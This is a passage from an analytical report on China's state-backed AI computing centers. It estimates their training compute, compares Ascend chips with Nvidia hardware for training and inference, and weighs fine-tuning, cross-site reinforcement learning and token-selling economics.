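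The Lingang cluster opened about six months before the announcement, which narrows the range. If China Telecom used 10,000 910Bs there for the whole time at 30 percent MFU, the chips performed about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to train a model that uses all trillion parameters for every token on at most 3 trillion tokens, a tenth of what developers now use. So either the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, or it received little training for its size.

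At about the same time, the company released a smaller model, TeleChat2-115B, whose training compute is easier to estimate. China Telecom says the model has 115 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that comes to 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice DeepSeek-V3's total. Lingang would have needed about 71 days at 30 percent MFU, or about 107 at 20 percent, so the claim is plausible.

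Outsiders can download TeleChat2-115B and test how well it answers, but these tests can't show which cards it was trained on or how often the training run failed. On those points they have to trust China Telecom, which has an interest in the reputation of its domestic cluster.

China Telecom has since moved to mixture-of-experts models. Its researchers report that they trained the TeleChat3 series, which ranges from 105 billion to over a trillion parameters, entirely on Ascend cards. The largest is comparable to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in total parameters. But if a model in the series used 5 billion parameters per token and learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training would take only 4.5 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash took.

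### China Mobile's Jiutian

China Mobile says its Jiutian model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That would make Jiutian the largest model known to have been trained on a state-backed cluster and put it in the middle of the range for competitive Chinese models.

China Mobile's two figures don't show whether Jiutian uses all its parameters for each token. Many recent models of this size are mixtures of experts, which use only some of them. If Jiutian used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below DeepSeek-V3's. To match DeepSeek-V3, it would have to use about 37 billion parameters per token, or nearly a fifth of its total.

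The Harbin cluster could have trained Jiutian even at the larger estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. With every card in use at 30 percent MFU, training would take 100 days. At the 17 to 20 percent that the chip-company manager's estimate implies for domestic clusters, it would take five to six months. Both times are long but practical, so the cluster's size doesn't rule out a model that uses all its parameters. It is safest to give Jiutian's training compute as a range, from about 2 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

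### What Pangu Ultra MoE shows about the chips

The most detailed evidence on large training runs with domestic chips comes from Huawei, a private company. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a report by its Pangu team, describes how the team trained a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 Ascend cards.

The team designed the model to suit the hardware. It wrote a simulator of the Ascend 910B that estimated how long each calculation, data transfer and memory access would take, and used it to compare about 10,000 possible designs. The chosen design had 61 layers and 256 experts per layer. In simulation, it trained nearly 15 percent faster than an otherwise identical design with 66 layers.

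The team checked the simulator against real training. One forward and backward pass through the model took 17.20 seconds on the 6,000 cards, compared with 15.49 in the simulation. In a smaller test with 128 cards, it took 3.40 seconds, compared with 3.03. The simulator underestimated the time by about a tenth in both tests because it treated the work as evenly spread and transfers as overlapping perfectly with calculation.

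Huawei then improved the training software. The software now sent data for experts in other servers across the slower network once, then distributed it over the fast links inside each server. It also moved experts between cards when some had too much work, and temporarily stored intermediate results in the server's main memory to save space on the cards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | about 4,000 | about 6,000 |
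| MFU | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| Tokens per second | 0.61 million | 1.46 million |

The number of cards rose by half, but the speed more than doubled. Most of Huawei's customers have no comparable team, so the 18.9 percent may be closer to what a skilled outsider would get at first.

The 30 percent MFU is about twice what the six-operations rule gives. When Huawei released the model publicly, it said the model uses 39 billion parameters for each token. By the rule, processing 1.46 million tokens a second then takes 0.34 EFLOPS of useful arithmetic, which is about 15 percent of the 2.26 EFLOPS peak of 6,000 910Bs. Huawei probably counted more operations per token, since the rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in a passage, which is considerable in long passages. Huawei may also have assumed a lower peak speed for the chip.

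The number of tokens per second avoids this problem. At 1.46 million tokens per second, the cluster would process 14 trillion tokens in 111 days without interruptions. By the rule, that takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as DeepSeek-V3. Six thousand 910Bs can therefore train a model at the lower end of the competitive Chinese range in about four months, with Huawei's best engineers in charge.

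Huawei made these measurements itself, and it is also the source of the claim that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1. The measurements show what the 910B can do. A local center with 6,000 of the same cards would have the same peak speed, but it would also need the network, software and people to train a similar model.

### Developers who went back to Nvidia

DeepSeek, by contrast, couldn't complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter. Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use the chips for the successor to R1, but it ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei engineers at its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

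The account is anonymous and concerns one company in 2025. But it deserves considerable weight, because DeepSeek is among the best in the world at using limited hardware efficiently and had direct help from the chipmaker. It is also consistent with ByteDance's and Tencent's plans to keep their Nvidia chips for training.

Huawei's and DeepSeek's experiences are compatible because the two companies started from different positions. Huawei designed Pangu Ultra MoE around the 910B and could change the chip's basic software whenever that software caused problems. DeepSeek already had a successful model design and training software for Nvidia chips, and it had to move both to a different chip. China Telecom's position is closer to DeepSeek's, so TeleChat2-115B is a more encouraging example than Pangu Ultra MoE for other users of domestic clusters.

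Hygon's cards, which Sugon 8000 uses, may be somewhat easier to adopt because developers program them with HIP, a platform modeled closely on Nvidia's CUDA. But moving a program to them can still take work. Fan and colleagues, most of whom work in Zhengzhou, had to rewrite the most demanding parts of a plasma simulation in a lower-level language because it relied on a software tool that no longer supported such cards. The new version solved a problem of fixed size only 1.88 times as fast on four accelerators as on one. This speedup doesn't measure MFU, since the program doesn't train a model.

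### How the clusters compare with the three bars

The table shows how long three past training runs would take on the state-backed clusters at 30 percent MFU. Nobody has published an MFU for a language model on Hygon cards, so the times for Sugon 8000 are the least certain.

| Cluster | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingang | 34 days | 100 days | 14 years |
| Harbin | 18 days | 54 days | 8 years |
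| Sugon 8000, 10,000 cards | 27 days | 80 days | 11 years |
| Sugon 8000, all cards | 3 days | 8 days | 14 months |

All of these clusters can easily train industry models. They can also train a competitive Chinese model in one to four months, and the claims about TeleChat2-115B and Jiutian suggest that the carriers have done so. At 17 to 20 percent MFU, training would take 50 to 75 percent longer, which would still be practical for most of these runs.

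None of them reaches the world frontier. A training run as large as Grok 4's would need 190 EFLOPS to finish in 100 days. Harbin has less than 4% of that, and Sugon 8000 has a quarter. Even if Li's team found a way to use all 100,000 of Sugon 8000's cards at once, the run would occupy the entire machine for over a year, and its 6,000 other tasks would have to run elsewhere.

### How they compare with foreign clusters

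The largest American clusters are more than ten times as fast as Sugon 8000. The two planned sites in the table come from a 2025 Epoch AI list that marks each as a single cluster.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Harbin, China Mobile | 7,000 | not published |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | about 48,000 | roughly 70 to 100 |
| Huawei Horinger (private) | 81,000 | not compared here |
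| New Carlisle, Amazon and Anthropic | about 700,000 | not compared here |
| Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's second phase, planned for 2026 | 760,000 | 941 |
| Colossus 2, xAI's second phase, planned for 2026 | 1.4 million | 1,564 |

Plans like this often run late or change. By September 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2's operating capacity at about 946 megawatts, well below the planned figure but around ten times the capacity of Sugon 8000.

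Sugon 8000 uses an estimated 70 to 98 megawatts, based on Xataka's report that the heat it produces in an hour is comparable to burning 12 tonnes of coal. The higher figure assumes the standard energy value for coal, and the lower one assumes poorer coal. Nearly all of the electricity goes to the computers, because the chips sit in a liquid that boils at about 50 °C and carries the heat away. Global Times puts total consumption at less than 1.04 times what the computers use.

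At 98 megawatts, Sugon 8000 has about 490 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 810 for the Abilene plan. One likely reason is that Chinese chipmakers have access only to older manufacturing processes. Another is that Sugon 8000 also has to perform 64-bit scientific calculations, which require circuits that take up chip space a pure AI accelerator could use for faster low-precision work.

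Lingang, Hohhot, Harbin and Sugon 8000 have a combined peak speed of about 64 EFLOPS, equivalent to 65,000 H100s. This is less than a tenth of New Carlisle's peak speed. The four clusters are also in different cities and use chips from at least two makers.

Public clusters lag behind private ones outside China too. Epoch AI found that the private share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The total speed of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year over that period, compared with 2.7-fold for private ones.

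China's state-backed builders plan to expand. Sugon has started on a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing research institute, according to China Securities Journal, and China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data-center parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). At Sugon 8000's efficiency, a gigawatt would support about 490,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six weeks at 30 percent MFU. But filling such a park would take about 640,000 Ascend 910Cs, about 50 percent more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

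## How well do the centers suit inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

A center too small for a large training run can still serve finished models, fine-tune them for customers or generate practice answers for reinforcement learning. In Huawei's own tests, the 910C generated answers at 84 to 89 percent of the speed that Nvidia's H800 and H100 reached in comparable tests, a smaller gap than in training. But most local centers have older cards, slower networks and fewer engineers than Huawei.

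### What inference requires of the hardware

Decode speed depends mainly on how fast a card can fetch the model's weights (the stored values of its parameters) from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper limit on the speed for one user:

**Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights**

A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. By this formula, a 910B can generate at most 46 tokens a second with it, a 910C 91, and an H100, whose bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second, about 96. The 910C's limit is close to the H100's, although it has only three-quarters of the arithmetic speed. At 16 bits, the limits would be a quarter as high and the model wouldn't fit on any of these cards alone. Storing models at lower precision can therefore help owners of old cards a lot, provided the answers remain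 good enough.

Prefill depends much more on arithmetic than decode does. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that Alibaba's Qwen3 needs about 100 times as much data from memory per calculation in decode as in prefill. Operators narrow this gap by processing many users' requests together.

Memory size limits how many users can share a fetch. The card stores intermediate results for every token in each conversation to avoid recalculating them, so longer conversations leave room for fewer users. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, a 910C handled 128 requests at a time with 1,024-token prompts and answers, and generated 2,733 tokens a second in total. With 4,096-token prompts and short answers, it handled 96 requests at a time and generated 1,943 tokens a second.

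Large mixture-of-experts models also need fast links among many cards. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends every token to eight of them. A server with eight cards and 96 requests per card processes 768 tokens at a time, so each expert gets an average of 24. With 160 cards at the same load, each expert gets 480, so a card can use an expert's weights for 20 times as many tokens each time it loads them. But the tokens have to travel between servers at every layer. *LIMINAL* (2025) similarly concludes that, for large models in general, designers have to balance bandwidth, memory size, arithmetic speed and the time that cards spend synchronizing.

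### Which centers can serve a leading model?

Just holding a leading model in memory takes surprisingly few cards. The table assumes that 92 percent of each card's memory is available, the setting Yu (2026) used on Ascend cards in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. The largest model in the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

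| Model | Weights at 8 bits (GB) | 910Bs needed | 910Cs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 300 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 28 | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3,000 | 51 | 26 |

These minimums cover only the weights, and a useful service needs more memory for its users' conversations. Still, a center of 100 PFLOPS, the size that CAICT recommends for inference, would have about 266 910B chips or 133 910C chips, and either set could hold any model in the table.

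Serving such a model cheaply takes a larger group. DeepSeek's service used units of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode, according to Zuo and colleagues. Huawei's test used 96 Ascend 910Cs for prefill and 160 for decode. The cards in a group must be the same kind and share a good network, so a center with several small batches of different cards may not have a large enough group.

A supernode makes this easier, but isn't essential. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports that sending tokens to experts and collecting the results took about 36 percent of the time per token, even on the supernode's fast links. On the 910C's cluster network, which is about an eighth as fast, this traffic could raise the time per token from 50 milliseconds to about 176 if the cards did no other work while waiting. DeepSeek hid much of this delay on H800s by splitting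 requests into two groups, so that the cards calculated for one group while the other exchanged data. The same method would work less well on older 910B servers, which have half the H800's network bandwidth per card.

Demand may be a harder limit for a small center. At 96 requests per card, Huawei's 160 decode cards answer 15,360 requests at once. A center that serves one county will rarely have that many users, and with fewer requests, each read of the model's weights from memory serves fewer of them. A local center without outside customers is therefore better off with a smaller model that needs only a server or two.

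### Published results on Ascend cards

The most detailed results come from Zuo and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 cards in a CloudMatrix384. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia cards. All the speeds in the table are tokens per second per card.

| System | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and SiliconFlow, 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| DeepSeek, H800, average in its service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
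| DeepSeek, H800, test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| SGLang (open-source serving software), H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 |

The 910C outperforms the average of DeepSeek's live service by 40 percent in prefill and 5 percent in decode, but that comparison favors the 910C because a live service has quiet hours and uneven requests. It reaches 72 to 90 percent of the speed of the two Nvidia tests in prefill and 84 to 89 percent in decode. DeepSeek's prefill test may reflect an almost perfectly even spread of work among the model's experts, which is hard to achieve in practice.

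The decode figures are less certain because they depend on an assumed success rate. The model predicts one token ahead and then checks the prediction, and Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70 percent of predictions were correct on both the 910C and the H100. The technique raised the 910C's speed by 6 to 49 percent, with smaller gains when the card handled many requests, so a somewhat lower success rate wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

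The speeds also depend on how long users will wait. At about 50 milliseconds per token, each user gets 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. When Huawei's engineers limited the time to 15 milliseconds, each card could handle only 8 requests at once instead of 96, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second. An operator who promises answers that fast needs almost four times as many cards to produce the same total output.

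Huawei stored the model at 8 bits for these tests. On 16 standard benchmarks, the model scored close to DeepSeek's official service. A later Huawei Cloud test on 144 910C cards reached 2,400 tokens a second per card, again at 50 milliseconds per token. Huawei conducted both tests on its own equipment, so they are better evidence of what the hardware can do than of what customers get.

The state-owned operator China Telecom tuned an Ascend supernode cluster at Shaoguan, in the Greater Bay Area hub, to run DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. CAICT reports that the tuning increased each card's output by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in several scenarios. The gain is relative to the same system before tuning, so it doesn't show how the cards compare with Nvidia's. CAICT also doesn't give the speed in tokens per second.

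The result is more useful as a measure of how much performance poor software can waste. Before the tuning, the cards delivered only 23 to 40 percent of what they did afterwards. The engineers had to combine small calculations into larger ones, separate prefill from decode, improve how the system stored conversations and change how it divided the model among cards. A local center without such a team could easily be stuck at the pre-tuning level.

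The experience of Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is probably closer to that of an ordinary customer. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 cards of 64 gigabytes each. One version graded the answers of 20 other models, and the other answered questions about images. To get both working, Yu had to apply 12 patches to Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Several features would have increased speed, but Yu had to leave them off because they caused errors.

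Even after the system started, the cards occasionally stopped under sustained load with low-level errors that ended the program, so Yu recommends software that detects failures and restarts the service. The image version eventually matched or exceeded a reference version's scores on two benchmarks. The study covers one machine and a new model with unusual components. Older text models would probably cause less trouble, but customers who want the newest models will often run into the same problems.

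### Are the western centers too far away?

The Economic Observer puts the one-way network delay from Inner Mongolia at 4.2 to 5.8 milliseconds, or 8.4 to 11.6 for a round trip. CAICT gives the following typical tolerances for AI services:

| Use | Tolerated delay (ms) | Share taken by the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Text chat and online customer service | 50 | 17–23% |
| Voice conversation with a robot | 100 | 8–12% |
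| Generating images and video | 200 | 4–6% |

CAICT doesn't specify whether these limits apply to the network or to the whole response. Even on the stricter reading, Inner Mongolia is close enough for all three. The network delay is negligible for a long answer, because the tokens arrive as a stream and distance delays only the start. An answer of 500 tokens at 50 milliseconds each takes 25 seconds, and the round trip adds about a hundredth of a second.

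The quoted delays can't apply to every destination. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond, so a signal can cover at most 1,160 kilometers in 5.8 milliseconds. That is far enough to reach Beijing from Hohhot but not Shanghai, which is about 1,400 kilometers away in a straight line. A round trip to Shanghai would take at least 14 milliseconds, still well below 50. At the official goal of 20 milliseconds between hubs, a round trip could take 40, which would be tight for chat if responses had to begin within 50.

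Text also needs very little bandwidth. Huawei's 160 decode cards generate about 311,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 10 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections carry. Video needs far more, but an ordinary commercial line can handle it.

Distant centers are too slow for some factory work. CAICT describes a battery maker whose system inspects each image for defects within 10 milliseconds, and sending data to Inner Mongolia and back could take that long on its own. Factories therefore run such models on site or nearby, but can train them at a distant center. Cloud gaming is also a poor fit because it usually needs a delay of less than 20 milliseconds.

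For most uses of language models, distance does little to explain why western centers are empty. Limits on moving data between provinces can rule out more customers than network delay does.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the easiest kind of training for a local center. One server with eight 910Bs could fine-tune a 10-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 18 hours at 30 percent MFU. The model's weights, gradients and optimizer states take up roughly 160 gigabytes, less than a third of the server's memory. The job needs no fast network between servers, and a fault would set the job back by hours at most.

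Many local centers already offer this service. According to CAICT, the center in Nanjing has tuned and adapted more than 150 mainstream models and supplied computing to over a hundred research institutes, universities and companies. Hangzhou's center uses only domestic hardware and software. It offers smaller versions of DeepSeek's models, which companies can train further on their own data, and has helped produce more than 30 industry models and over 200 applications and solutions. In Wuhan, a 400-PFLOPS center that opened in May 2021 has attracted over 400 companies and helped develop more than 300 solutions.

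These figures are hard to interpret. Nanjing's 150 models are existing models that engineers optimized for the center's equipment. An "application" could be a program that a hospital uses every day or a demonstration that nobody used again. CAICT doesn't report how many customers came back, what they paid or how many card-hours they used.

The counts are also a poor measure of how full a center is, because fine-tuning jobs are so small. A 100-PFLOPS center has about 33 servers with eight 910Bs each. If each of Hangzhou's 30 industry models took one job of the size above, it could finish all 30 in a day. With a hundred attempts per model, the work would take about ten weeks, so a center could serve its region well and still be idle for most of the year.

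Steady use is more likely where one organization keeps improving its own models. The carmaker Changan and the internet company Baidu built a 1.42-EFLOPS center for work such as automated driving. CAICT reports that Changan has used it for more than 30,000 training runs and has collected almost 100 million labeled images. A transport company in Yunnan, in southwestern China, has a 100-PFLOPS center for its roads and traffic systems and has put it to 36 uses so far. Unlike many local governments, these owners knew what they needed computing for.

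### Reinforcement learning across several sites

In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, a paper from ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describe a cycle of three stages:

1. Copies of the model answer a large set of questions, such as math problems. Engineers call these practice answers rollouts.
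2. A program, another model or a person scores the answers.
3. The training cards adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and send the new weights to the cards that generate answers.

The first stage of reinforcement learning, generating answers, is a form of inference and can take more than 90 percent of the total time. Chips don't need to exchange data with other sites while generating answers, so a developer can spread this work across several centers. The centers can use different makes of chip, because each runs its own complete copy of the model. Reinforcement learning therefore suits scattered centers with different chips much better than pre-training does, as long as every center has enough memory for the model.

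The main delay caused by distance is the time it takes to send the new weights. Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Ye and colleagues report that updates typically happen every few minutes to every few tens of minutes. If a site generates answers for ten minutes and then waits 80 seconds for new weights, it loses about 12 percent of its time. At 30 minutes between updates, it loses 4 percent. Over a 10-gigabit line, the transfer would take 13 minutes, which is too slow for updates every ten minutes.

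The data that travels back is tiny by comparison. A hundred million tokens of answers come to about 400 megabytes, which the 100-gigabit line can carry in a thirtieth of a second. Pre-training across two sites is much more demanding because the sites must exchange gradients at every step, often every few seconds.

More sites make the transfers harder. If the training center sent a terabyte to each of 20 sites over one 100-gigabit line, a single update would take 27 minutes. There are ways to reduce this cost:

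- **Sending one copy to each site.** In ByteDance's TensorHub system, cards can fetch the weights from any other card that already has them, so the same data doesn't have to cross the slow line repeatedly.
- **Sending only the changes.** *AuroraRL* (2026) takes advantage of the fact that an update changes only some of the weights. If 1 percent of the weights in a one-terabyte model changed, the new values and their positions would take up about 30 gigabytes and arrive in 2.4 seconds.
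- **Continuing with old weights.** The sites can keep generating answers while the new version is on its way. The answers then come from a slightly outdated model, which can make training unstable.

*GEPO* (Zheng, Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem. Training programs normally correct for outdated answers by weighting each one according to how likely the new model is to write it compared with the old one. As the two models diverge, a few answers can get extreme weights and dominate the update. GEPO calculates the weights from an average over a group of answers, so the weights vary less. Zheng and colleagues designed the method for distant sites with unequal hardware.

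ByteDance has tested reinforcement learning with the cards that train the model in one data center and the cards that generate its answers in another. In the test, TensorHub cut the time that the answering cards spent waiting for weights by up to 19 times. However, the model had only 9 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take up almost 180 times as much space, so the result is only modest evidence that this setup would work for leading models.

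Ye and colleagues also report that ByteDance uses TensorHub in its regular work, including on spare cards that other jobs can reclaim at any time. If a spare card drops out, the others keep working, and a replacement copies the weights from one of them. This approach is promising for idle centers, since a fault or a higher-paying customer at one site wouldn't stop the run. But ByteDance is a private company, and its cross-site test used Nvidia chips.

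State-backed centers would also have few potential customers, because only companies that develop advanced models need reinforcement learning on this scale. Another obstacle is that these companies would have to copy an unreleased model, one of their most valuable secrets, to machines that someone else runs. They may be more willing to trust a large telecom carrier with it than dozens of city-owned companies.

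### Token demand and "token factories"

Inference has by far the largest pool of potential customers. China's daily token use was about 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026, according to National Data Administration data cited by CAICT. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) puts daily use in June at more than 500 trillion and attributes part of the demand to agents, programs that repeatedly read documents, call tools and check the results.

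The June and March figures may not come from the same data series. A later CAICT report also gives about 500 trillion for June but describes this as nearly four times the December level, which implies more than 125 trillion in December, not 100 trillion. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) describes an official blue book from November that still used the March figure. Growth since March is therefore probably less than the 3.6-fold increase the two totals suggest, but clearly large.

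Based on Huawei's test speeds, processing the 500 trillion tokens with a model like DeepSeek-R1 would keep about 700,000 910Cs busy around the clock, or about a quarter of the national capacity in June. This rough estimate assumes that 10 percent of the tokens are output and the rest are input, and that operators can reuse stored results for 56 percent of the input, as DeepSeek did. Smaller models would need fewer cards, while operators who are less efficient or have to keep cards ready for the busiest hours would need more.

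The average domestic price in CAICT's comparison of model services rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, Global Times reports. Use has risen too, which suggests that supply is short. A shortage would help a center that can offer a competitive service.

Chongqing's computing plan calls for clusters of over 10,000 cards at the city's base in Xinjiang. These are to become a low-cost "token factory", where the operator installs a model and charges for tokens instead of renting out cards. A platform in Wuhu, in the Yangtze delta hub, already offers companies Qwen and DeepSeek models this way. Lichuan's center filled up quickly with a similar service.

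Centers could earn more by selling tokens than by renting out cards. Huawei's 256-card system generates about 4.4 million tokens per card each hour. If CAICT's average price is for a million tokens, the usual unit, those tokens would bring in about 59 yuan, compared with 10 to 21 yuan for renting out an H800 for an hour. But no center runs at full load all day, and CAICT's average may include models that only their developers can sell. Any center can offer an open model such as DeepSeek's, so competition should push down its price.

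Cheap electricity in western China saves little here too. Generating a million tokens takes about 0.3 kilowatt-hours, so at the prices Global Times reports, a center in Inner Mongolia would save about 0.13 yuan compared with one in the east, or 1 percent of the average price of those tokens. The results at Shaoguan show that better software could easily save more.

The central government seems aware that token factories could repeat the earlier building boom. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, promised better standards for measuring tokens, billing for them and judging their quality, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*. His agency also wants to prevent "low-quality duplication".

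### Does this inference free better chips for training?

Even if the state-backed centers never train a leading model, they could help the developers who do. A developer could run inference on the centers' Ascend cards and free its Nvidia cards for training. Ascend cards are at less of a disadvantage in inference than in training.

If a company moved its inference to 10,000 910Cs, it could free about 8,400 to 10,500 H800s at the decode speeds above. Those H800s could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 36 to 45 days at 30 percent MFU. Training the model on the 910Cs instead would take about 50 days at the same MFU, or 75 to 88 days at the 17 to 20 percent that may be more typical of domestic clusters. Compared with training at those lower rates, using the 910Cs for inference and the H800s for training could roughly halve the training time without additional chips.

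ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have already planned or chosen this division of labor, and Chinese officials reportedly favor it too.

How much the company benefits depends on which chips it would otherwise use for inference. Many of them are probably H20s, which are good at decode but very slow at training, so replacing them with Ascend cards would free many chips but little training capacity.

The freed chips also have to be in the same place to be useful for one large pre-training run. A thousand H800s in each of ten cities would be useful only for experiments and smaller runs. Companies that built their inference sites close to users may have their chips spread out in this way.

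The companies must also be willing to use the state-backed centers. A private developer can get the same benefit without the centers by buying its own Ascend cards, as ByteDance planned to. DeepSeek could also benefit indirectly if customers of its own service switched to a token factory that runs its open model. It would then need fewer chips for inference, but it would lose income that helps pay for training.

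Token use is rising so fast that new inference centers may never free up any chips already in service. The centers would still matter if they kept companies from moving training chips to inference. Measuring that would require knowing how companies divide their Nvidia chips between training and inference, which the large developers don't publish.
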